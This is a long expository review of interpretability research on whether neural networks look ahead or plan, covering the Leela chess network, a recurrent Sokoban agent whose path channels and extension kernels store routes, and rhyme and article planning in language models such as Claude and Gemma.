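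Another objection is that Leela learned from the results of search and may simply reproduce them, as in amortisation. This could explain why it outputs good moves, but not why its preference for a first move depends on activations at the third move's square. The policy's training target records how often the search tried each first move. It does not label the third move, so Leela must have learned any representation of that move because it helped predict the first. Still, training a network to imitate search may make it more likely to develop look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

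Defenders of the heuristics explanation can also cite weak play in unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the chess transformer Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations is rated 2750 in standard chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order but move as usual, so a procedure that computes consequences should still work. However, this is a different network from Leela, and look-ahead could also fail in Chess960 if the network judged the resulting positions by familiar patterns.

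Finally, Jenner and colleagues tested only for the correct line, so their results are evidence of look-ahead but not of planning.

### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments on the same network to later moves and to positions with two plausible lines. Cruz sorted the puzzles by where successive moves land. In the table, each letter stands for a square, so AAC means that the opponent replies on the square where the player has just moved, and the player then moves to a different square.

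| Pattern of three successive moves | Typical case | Effect of patching the last move's square |
|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures a sacrificed piece, and the player continues elsewhere | strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | moderate |
| ACC | The player captures on the square of the opponent's reply | weak |

The same order appeared for moves 1 to 3 and moves 3 to 5, and less consistently for moves 5 to 7. L12H12 also carried information from the fifth move's square to the first move's square in some types of puzzle. This suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at different depths rather than having separate rules for each depth.

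The effects are weaker for moves further ahead. For the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, patching had a small effect, and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that this is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

Other results suggest that attention heads specialise. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more when it doesn't. In three-move puzzles of the types ABC and ACC, patching any single head had little effect. If Leela has a general look-ahead procedure, it does not use the same heads in every position.

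To study alternative lines of play, Cruz searched about four million puzzles and found 609 suitable positions. In each, Leela gave two first moves at least 30 percent probability each and assigned high probability to a particular continuation of each line. The two lines also used different squares, and neither ended in an immediate mate.

Suppose one candidate is a knight move that prepares a rook move, and the other is a bishop move that prepares a queen move. Cruz found that patching the queen's future square often made the knight move more likely, and patching the rook's future square often made the bishop move more likely. The effects were smaller than in the earlier experiments, and Cruz plotted them for four groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

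This is evidence that Leela looks ahead along more than one line, but only weak evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of the bishop move makes the others more likely. Each candidate move could depend on its own continuation without any component that compares the two continuations. Consistent with this, L12H12 seemed to carry information within each line but not between them.

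Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation in BT4. They approximated its attention heads and MLPs with components in which only a few features are active at a time. Many of these features are easier to interpret than neurons. They then removed features one at a time to find those that most affected each of the two most likely moves. Of the features that ranked in the top 100 for at least one move, only about 7 percent on average ranked in the top 100 for both. In positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1 percent on average and those for the rival move by only 1.8 percent.

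The two moves therefore seem to compete mainly at the output. Whether this counts as planning depends on how much comparison planning requires. Leela's choice can depend on representations of two different futures, which comes close to the definition of planning. But neither study shows that the network evaluates each line's final position and ranks the lines accordingly.

Lin and colleagues also traced the knight sacrifice on g6. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and other features passed this information to g6, where BT4 also represented that the pawn on h7 could capture the knight. Many of the features they identified detect narrow patterns, such as the squares a bishop can reach. The network therefore has many specific rules, which fits the bag-of-heuristics explanation, but here some of them form a sequence that carries information from a future move to the present one. The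 tracing is a case study, and for some parts of the network its approximations explain only a little over 60 percent of the variation in the original output.

Cruz acknowledges that these experiments cannot settle whether Leela truly plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that the last layers discard

Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that Leela fails because they could not tell which of the many wrong lines it might be representing. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked for a representation of the correct line in such puzzles. They first posted the study in August 2025 and have since revised it.

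An adapted logit lens shows which moves the chess network Leela prefers after each layer. It sets the contributions of all later layers to zero, keeps the rescaling steps between them, and passes the result to the network's usual last step. In one puzzle that Leela solves, early layers favoured greedy captures, layer 9 favoured checks, and layer 12 favoured a rook move that prepares an attack. Only the final output favoured the correct knight sacrifice. Playing strength also increases with depth, from a rating of 351 at the input to 1117 after layer 11 and 2268 at the output.

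In many other puzzles, an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first, but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. They also required Leela to give more than 50 percent probability to each later move of the solution once the preceding correct moves had been played.

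Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3 percent involve a sacrifice and 45.6 percent end in checkmate. In 68.3 percent, Leela chooses a quiet move instead. The filters alone don't explain the high share of sacrifices, since in a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, 57 percent of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of those Leela solved. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the positions after the correct move and after the move it had chosen, its value estimates gave the correct move a higher chance of winning in 97.0 percent of cases.

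One possible explanation is that look-ahead fails in these positions and intermediate layers find the solution by luck or by a rule such as "prefer checks". Such a rule could often work, since 76.9 percent of the correct moves are checks. To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

Again, patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect in the middle to late layers. Removing the L12H12 weight lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, and in 61.6 percent it had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 weights. A probe identified the third move in up to 79 percent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 percent of solved ones. Look-ahead therefore appears to work in forgotten puzzles much as it does in those that Leela solves.

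Look-ahead may not be the only reason the correct move ranks first in the intermediate layers. Sandmann and colleagues examined forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer. Removing the L12H12 weight displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles. It stayed first in the rest, perhaps because other heads carry the same information or because simpler preferences also favour it.

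### Aggressive and safe play

The replacement of sacrifices by quiet moves suggests that the last layers favour safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used scores from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with hand-written rules for features such as king safety. For each layer and feature, they calculated

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(now)].

Δc is the average change in a feature's score, c, when each legal move m is picked with the probability π(m) that a given layer assigns to it. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats or expose the opposing king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

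To test whether this shift causes the failures, the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, using a direction calculated from ordinary positions rather than puzzles. At layer 13, just before the final layer, this raised the solve rate on the 10,000 puzzles from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed but lost 129 it had previously solved. On the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the same setting recovered 71.7 percent. Steering along random directions helped much less.

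This supports the idea that safety preferences help to suppress the solutions, but steering may do more than remove that suppression. The added vector was large, at half the length of the average activation at that layer. With steering, the network also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles in the broader set that no layer had previously solved, compared with 62.4 percent of the forgotten ones. Some of the gain probably comes from a general push towards aggressive moves, which are often correct in puzzles. One would expect the higher rate for forgotten puzzles if the network had already partly worked out their solutions.

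Lin and colleagues found a more specific case in BT4, in a position where White could give checkmate in one move by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move only 28.8 percent probability and preferred a pawn capture. When the researchers removed the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the mate rose to 90.6 percent. Removing the pawn itself from the board had almost the same effect, although the pawn seems to have nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn made the defence look stable and led the network to prefer a cautious move.

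Sandmann and colleagues tested whether Leela preferred the quiet moves in the forgotten puzzles only because it was copying the search that produced its training data. They ran that search on the puzzles with its original settings. On average, 93.1 percent of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 percent of puzzles. In 77.5 percent of cases, the network's preferences just before the final layer were closer to the search result than its final output was. Training would therefore have rewarded Leela for playing the solution if these positions had occurred in it.

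The safety preference seems instead to be a heuristic that usually works but that Leela applies too broadly. The final layer improves the network's play overall, even though it worsens performance on these puzzles. Miłosz and colleagues found that in BT4, too, the correct move often remains close to the top, ranking second in 71 percent of the puzzles that BT4 failed.

### How look-ahead and priors compete

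These results fit a mixture in which look-ahead is one influence on the output and learned priors, meaning general preferences for certain kinds of move, are another. In simplified form,

score(m) = L(m) + P(m),

where L(m) is what look-ahead contributes to the score of move m, and P(m) is what the priors contribute. Suppose that look-ahead favours a sacrifice over a quiet move by 3 points. If the priors favour the quiet move by 2 points, Leela sacrifices. If they favour it by 4, Leela plays the quiet move, although L has not changed. The real network does not add the two so neatly, because later layers also transform what earlier layers have computed.

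The interventions act on different parts of this sum. Removing the L12H12 weight reduces L for the correct move, while steering against safety changes P. Look-ahead alone does not easily explain forgotten puzzles, in which Leela represents the winning continuation but plays something else. A pure bag of heuristics could explain this failure as a conflict between aggressive and safe rules, but it would still need to explain why cutting a connection from the square of a later move reduces support for the aggressive move.

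Look-ahead itself may consist of several mechanisms. Cruz found a difference between L12H12 and L12H17 that suggests the network uses partly separate routes for checkmates and other tactics. The network could therefore combine look-ahead with heuristics and still lack unified planning, which would require one procedure for all these positions.

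## Plans found in the weights of a Sokoban network

The experiments on Leela show that its choice of move can depend on a later move, but not how the network arrives at that later move. Researchers have learned more about how a much smaller network, with 1.29 million parameters, plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They have worked out from its weights much of how it builds a route for a box.

### The game and the network

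In Sokoban, an agent moves around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target. It pushes a box by walking into it and cannot pull one, so a box in a corner is stuck there. A box at the entrance to a corridor can cut the agent off from everything behind it. An agent that always makes the nearest useful push can make a level unsolvable within a few moves. The standard levels have an 8×8 playing area with four boxes and four targets.

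In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks to play Sokoban from rewards alone. The networks gained reward for placing boxes and finishing the level, and lost a little reward with every step. They had no component that simulates the game. The best network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), solved 99 percent of new levels from the easiest set.

Unlike Leela, the DRC carries a memory, called its hidden state, from one move to the next. In the version that later studies analysed, three layers hold this state, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. The network updates its channels by convolution. The same kernel, a small grid of weights, is applied at every square and computes the new value there from the old values at that square and its eight neighbours.

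Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, performing nine layers of computation in sequence. Each run is called a tick. After the last tick, an MLP turns the state of the last layer into a move up, down, left or right.

### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more ticks to process the same board. The DRC then solved about 5 percent more medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory is not laid out like the board, did not improve.

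Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with their own DRC in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Six extra steps raised its solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, though the gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. In the levels the agent solved only with extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

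The agent also sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, which gives it more time to compute, although every step reduces its reward. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about 75 percent of these early circles, so most of them probably serve to prolong the computation. The forum post *Pacing Outside the Box* calls the effect of thinking time "highly suggestive of planning".

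Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour: an agent plans if it copes with new situations, learns from little data and benefits from time to think. The DRC meets that definition, but so could a network full of complex heuristics. A kernel mostly passes information one square at a time, so a rule such as "do not block a corridor that has a box at its far end" may need several ticks for information to arrive from the far end. Extra ticks would then improve play even if the network never considered a sequence of moves. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the thinking time a level needs does not correlate with how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, examines to solve it, so if the DRC searches, it does so differently from A*.

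### Probes for future pushes

Bush and colleagues studied the internals of a DRC they had trained. They gave every square two labels: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so they can't be read directly off the board.

Each linear probe was given only the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square. In the middle layer, these probes predicted each of the four push directions with an F1 score between 0.91 and 0.93. A probe given only the contents of that square on the board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. With the eight neighbouring squares included, the activation probes scored 0.93 to 0.94 and the board probes scored 0.40 to 0.42. The agent's own steps were harder to predict, and the single-square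 activation probes scored about 0.82 on them in the middle layer.

The board probes are weak baselines because they have no access to the rest of the level. The comparison shows that the network has combined information from elsewhere in the level about where boxes will go, but not how it did so.

Bush and colleagues then drew the predicted pushes as arrows on the board and followed them from tick to tick. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In one level, the arrows first led a box into a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few ticks later, they showed a longer route that left the corridor free. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and then one route changed to lead to another target.

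The plans also responded to some changes in the level. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows moved around it. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the arrows sometimes stayed where they were. These examples all come from handmade levels, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

A larger test used levels in which the most tempting first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its end. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. A route that grows backward from the far end of the corridor would produce this pattern, but so would a heuristic that acts only after information arrives from the far end, so the test does not decide between the two explanations.

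### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent uses these representations, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at the squares of the short route, and the direction for the desired move to those at the first square of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

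| Layer | Agent's path | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random controls varied widely between sets of directions, but the learned directions worked clearly better on average. The board stayed the same, so rules that map the board directly to a move cannot explain the change. The researchers marked only one square of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. However, much of the effect came from closing the short route. Without that step, success fell, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route.

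Adding a missing part of the plan could also replace extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues made 200 further corridor levels, none of which the agent solved without extra steps. When they added a direction to the representations at the entrance, for example to show that the agent would later walk into the corridor, it solved levels that it otherwise failed.

In a later revision of their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues objected that these were toy levels. They edited the activations more precisely and tested the edits on difficult standard levels, where changing a box's direction had the intended effect on the agent's action in 49.3 percent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they counted a case as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without obviously trapping the box. Changing the agent's own direction succeeded in only 7.1 and 20.7 percent of cases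 on the same two measures. The plan therefore seems to consist mainly of the boxes' routes.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested AI research agents on the study by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-authored. They gave the agents the Sokoban network and the research question but withheld the findings. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings, and they did better on probes than on interventions. The agents did not discover that the network plans both forward from boxes and backward from targets. The original study based that claim on inspecting examples, so evidence from the weights is especially useful for evaluating it.

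### Channels that store a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the DRC from the 2024 study and found that they could read its plan without probes. Many individual channels store part of a route directly. If a channel for "right" is strongly active at a square, a box that reaches that square will go right. They inspected all 96 channels and sorted them into groups.

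| Group | Channels | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where a box will move in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Future movement in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's immediate move |
| Entities | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

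The 59 path channels consist of the groups for box movement, agent movement and combined paths. Some cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This split allows a plan to move two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times. A long-term channel holds the later push, which moves to a short-term channel after the agent has made the earlier push.

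To test these labels, the researchers erased what a set of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute their values from a single observation. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. To account for the difference in set size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3 percent. The path channels therefore hold most of the memory the network needs for difficult levels.

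The researchers also edited the channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent take a different action. They succeeded in 88.1 percent of cases when they edited the box and agent movement channels together, 86.3 percent with the box channels alone and 53.2 percent with the agent channels alone. The agent channels scored lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. An edit counted as successful if it could produce any alternative action. By the same measure, the earlier probes scored 82.5 percent for boxes and 20.7 percent for the agent, so using individual channels worked only slightly better than using probes for boxes but much better for the agent.

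### How kernels extend a path

Kernels that take the board as input activate path channels around boxes and targets. Other kernels then extend these activations into a route, square by square. If a box goes right from one square, it arrives at the next square to the right, so a forward kernel activates "right" there too. A backward kernel activates "right" in the square to the left, because a box that has to go right from a certain square could have come from there. Weaker kernels allow the route to turn.

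In simplified form, let R(r, c) and D(r, c) be the activations for "right" and "down" at row r and column c, with rows counted from the top. The next value of R(r, c) then increases with

R(r, c) + w · [R(r, c − 1) + R(r, c + 1)] + v · [D(r − 1, c) + D(r, c + 1)] − u · D(r, c) + e(r, c).

The terms with w extend a path forward and backward in a straight line, and those with v extend it in both directions through a turn. Since w is larger than v, paths tend to continue straight. The term with u makes the two directions compete at the same square. The last term, e, is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls. The real network has several channels for each direction and combines their values in a more complicated way, but these are the main influences that Taufeeque and colleagues describe.

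This example uses a 3×3 grid with a box at (1, 1), a target at (3, 3) and walls at (1, 3), (2, 2) and (2, 3). It assumes that the agent can always get behind the box, and it ignores everything outside the grid. The box's only route to the target is down, down, right, right. The table shows where the two directions are active, leaving out weak turns towards walls.

| Stage | "Down" | "Right" |
|---|---|---|
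| 1. Start at the box and the target | (1, 1) | (1, 1), (3, 2) |
| 2. Extend by one square | (1, 1), (2, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 2), (3, 1), (3, 2) |
| 3. Connect and prune | (1, 1), (2, 1) | (1, 1) weakly, (3, 1), (3, 2) |
| 4. Compete at the box | (1, 1), (2, 1) | (3, 1), (3, 2) |

At first, both directions are possible at the box, and "right" is active just left of the target. In stage 2, paths grow down and right from the box, and a third path grows backward from the target to (3, 1). In stage 3, the downward path reaches (3, 1), where it can turn right and join the path from the target, so the two reinforce each other. The rightward path along the top row meets the wall at (1, 3), which has a negative value. The backward kernel carries this value to (1, 2) and then towards the box, cancelling the path. In stage 4, "down" is stronger than "right" at the box and suppresses it.

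The agent channels then copy the box's route, shifted to the squares the agent must push from. They also extend a path from the agent to the box. The next-action channels extract the first step and pass it to the final MLP.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning and the competition by disabling them. On a 20×20 level, a path growing backward from the target ran into a wall, and the negative value there removed it back to an earlier junction, where another path took over. When they made the values at the wall positive, the plan went through the wall. They repeated this edit in 512 levels at moments when part of a plan was about to disappear next to a negative square. The edit preserved that part in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 percent in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions. In a level with two equally good routes, removing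 the kernels between "down" and "right" left both routes active.

### Larger boards and other training runs

The network was trained on 10×10 boards, counting the outer walls. If the same kernels can extend a path anywhere, they should also work on larger boards. The final MLP accepts only 10×10 boards, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe that reads out the next action. The network then solved a 20×20 level but failed on a 40×40 version because the activations faded after 10 to 15 squares.

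The network solved the 40×40 level after the researchers strengthened its path extension kernels. The main text of the study gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but the appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4. According to the appendix, the researchers also scaled all the kernels that update the hidden state from its earlier values, and scaling only those of the path channels worked less well. Whichever factor is right, the experiment supports the proposed mechanism, because the researchers used it to predict why the network failed and then corrected the failure without further training. But only a narrow range of factors works, and the strengthened network still fails on larger levels.

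The same structure appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points. An automatic method found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels in each. All four had forward and backward extension kernels, and most of them clearly showed the competition between directions. In the main network, this competition developed within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

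### What the architecture supplies

Each kernel fits the definition of a heuristic fairly well, since it responds only to a small area of the board. A route appears only because the network applies the kernels repeatedly, using the output of each tick as the input to the next. The kernels are therefore not an unordered bag of heuristics whose outputs the network adds up.

Part of this unity comes from the architecture. Convolution applies the same kernel at every square, so the network can hardly learn a rule that works only in one place. OthelloGPT, whose architecture has no such constraint, learned separate rules for particular lines of squares. The DRC's use of the same rule across the board is therefore weak evidence that training itself favours general procedures. Guez and colleagues' simpler recurrent network, which had no board-shaped memory, solved only 74 percent of the easiest levels.

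Repeating the layers within a step matters less. Guez and colleagues also trained a DRC with nine different layers that each run once per step. It learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94 percent of medium levels, compared with 91.5 percent for the version with three layers that run three times per step. It still carried a hidden state from one step to the next.

During training, the network must have learned what its kernels do, since nothing in the architecture makes "right" spread to the right, extends paths back from targets, gives walls negative values or makes directions compete. Together, these learned parts form a procedure that the network applies to different boxes and layouts. This is better evidence for unified planning than any result from Leela, although the network's architecture makes such a procedure easy to learn.

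The clean description is also partly an average, because Taufeeque and colleagues averaged many extension kernels to get the typical ones, and most individual kernels do not show the ideal pattern. Their labels also fit some channels better than others. A simple model based on the board and future moves predicted the box channels with a correlation of 0.66, but the 29 combined path channels with only 0.48, not much better than the 0.40 for unlabeled channels.

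The 21 unlabelled channels probably store little of the plan, since erasing the memory of all 37 non-path channels did limited damage. They could still contribute to calculations within a single step, which this ablation leaves intact. The researchers can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes its plan for no good reason.

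### Connecting paths or comparing outcomes

Planning also requires the network to predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to choose what to do. The extension kernels predict where a box will be after a push, and the negative values encode that it cannot enter a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model, a model of how actions change the game.

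It is less clear that the network compares the outcomes of complete plans. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues searched for a representation of how good each plan is and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. In their later study, they note similarities between the path channels and a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will bring. Targets strengthen the paths that lead to them, obstacles weaken others, and the network selects the strongest one. Both the forum post and the later study therefore call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

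One experiment shows how limited this evaluation is. The researchers built a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They wrote both routes into the hidden state, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both and took the longer one, although every step reduces the reward. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, the network took the shorter. It seems to take whichever route connects first or most strongly, without measuring length. In normal play, short routes usually connect first, so the agent looks as if it compares lengths.

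The network therefore does more than react to patterns on the board. It forms possible routes, discards those that a wall blocks, and acts on one that reaches a target. This meets the definition of planning in a modest form, because whether a route works is the only consequence that the known mechanism clearly evaluates. Bush and colleagues' examples suggest that the network also detects when one box would block another or take its target. The kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues describe do not yet explain how, and such conflicts are a large part of what makes Sokoban difficult.

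## Interventions on planned words in language models

In chess and Sokoban, researchers know that a plan should consist of moves. It is rarely so clear what a plan for ordinary text should contain, but it is nearly as clear for rhyming couplets, because the first line largely determines how the second must end. The earlier words of the second line remain open. A language model, which writes one token at a time, could produce the rhyme in two ways. It could choose a rhyme word before starting the second line and write towards it, or it could choose one only when the line is about to end.

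A finished couplet often looks the same whether or not the model planned the rhyme, so researchers look for traces of the rhyme word in the model's activations at the end of the first line. Such a trace may predict the second line's ending without contributing to it, in which case it isn't a plan. For example, if the first line ends in "light", the model may immediately represent "night" because the two words are associated, then produce "night" several words later through a separate association with "light".

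Researchers in this area usually say a model is planning when it prepares for a word it will write later. Such preparation is closer to look-ahead than to planning as Bush and colleagues define it.

### Claude's rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out where "rabbit" came from, they used the same tracing method that Anthropic applied to the sum 36 + 59.

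Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise. Features for the sound of "it" activated these word features, which later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

When the researchers suppressed Claude's "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude tended to write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. In another experiment, they suppressed both candidate words and added a feature for "green" from a different poem, intervening on one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases.

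These results contradict the simple deflationary reading for Claude. Suppressing the trace at the line break changes the ending, so the trace contributes to it. A rhyme association also cannot explain why Claude ends a line with "green" after one that ends with "light".

The words before the line's ending also changed. Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "like" back through the model and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison. When a word was injected, however, the rest of the line led up to it to varying degrees. After a line about moonlight, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the earlier words lead up to "green", but after a line about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where they do not. The 70 percent figure counts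 only endings, so it does not measure how often the earlier words led up to them.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed these features in the other poems or Claude does not always prepare its rhymes. They also present their case studies as examples where the method worked, so the results show that Claude can prepare a rhyme but not how often it does.

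### The same couplet, improvised

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes.

One study counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a word that came later and if suppressing it early changed the next token, changed at least one token before the later word, and made the later word disappear. No feature met these criteria on the poem. The researchers inspected the circuit for "habit" by hand and found one group of features for sounds and another for compulsion, which responded to phrases such as "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step.

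Here the model uses a small bag of heuristics. One cue favours words with the right sound, another favours words related to compulsion, and "habit" fits both. This explanation is based on manual inspection of one circuit, and Nainani and colleagues call it a working hypothesis.

The same model did meet their criteria in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has the index 1 in Python. When the researchers suppressed a feature that promotes "1", the model closed the bracket early without writing the index. The model improvised in other tasks, and even at other tokens of the same task.

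### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, a model represents properties of a later word at an earlier position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. They tested both in 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

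To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", researchers computed a steering vector from 85 first lines for each rhyme. They added it with a strength of 1.5 at a single token of a new first line, either the last word or the line break after it. For each of ten rhyme families, they used 20 test lines and sampled 50 continuations of each.

Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. Except for those worst at rhyming, the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

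The intervention's success at the last word is weak evidence of forward planning, because that word is the rhyme cue. Making "brick" look like a word that rhymes with "pain" changes the rhyme the model has to match. A model that improvises would attend to the altered cue near the end of the line and rhyme with it.

Maar and colleagues' test of backward planning is more informative. They took second lines that the models had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed the last word along with the first line, which had set the rhyme. They then asked the models for a new last word. All models chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme family, the models chose a word from that family about as often as they chose the original family for normal lines.

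This result would not occur if the rhyme influenced only the model's choice of last word, because the earlier words in the line already favour the rhyme. For example, after a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", and "golden" makes "light" likely even without the first line.

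A more elaborate deflationary reading remains possible. The sound of "night" could be associated with both "golden" and "light", since poems often use these words together. The cue would then favour each word separately, and the model would not need to represent the ending when it writes "golden". Because the steering changes the cue itself, its results are consistent with both this explanation and planning.

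In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried much of the effect of steering at the line break. In four selected couplets, transferring only these heads' outputs from the steered run recovered 59 to 93 percent of the shift between the two continuations, measured where the steered and unsteered lines diverge. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they mostly affect the output near the end of the second. This pattern fits a late lookup of the rhyme at least as well as an early plan.

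These models also seem to represent a rhyme sound more than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "light" and "night", they changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B. In Claude, by contrast, Anthropic's researchers could inject a particular word.

### "A" or "an" before an unwritten noun

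The choice between "a" and "an" provides a shorter version of the same test, because a model must make it before writing the noun. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The correct article was "an" for 105 of the descriptions.

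All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest also wrote "a" wherever "an" was correct, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right. Some models had features for the upcoming noun even when they chose the wrong article.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the description evokes "accountant" and "an" through separate associations by intervening on the noun features just before the article. In cases that a model had got right, setting these features to zero lowered the probability of "an". In cases that it had got wrong, multiplying them by five raised that probability sharply, while intervening on random features did not. The model therefore uses its representation of the noun to choose the article. The same interventions hardly affected "a", probably because it is the default and doesn't depend on the noun features.

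They also checked whether the "accountant" feature has an output direction close to that of "an". When they froze all other features, leaving only this direct effect, the interventions had much less effect. The noun features therefore work largely through other features, including some that promote "an".

In a further test, Hanna and Ameisen activated the noun features while the models continued short children's stories. The planned noun often appeared, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. They take this as more evidence that the noun features do not promote the article directly. It also shows that a representation can produce a later word without making the model prepare for it. The article mechanism may work only in sentences that already call for an article and a noun.

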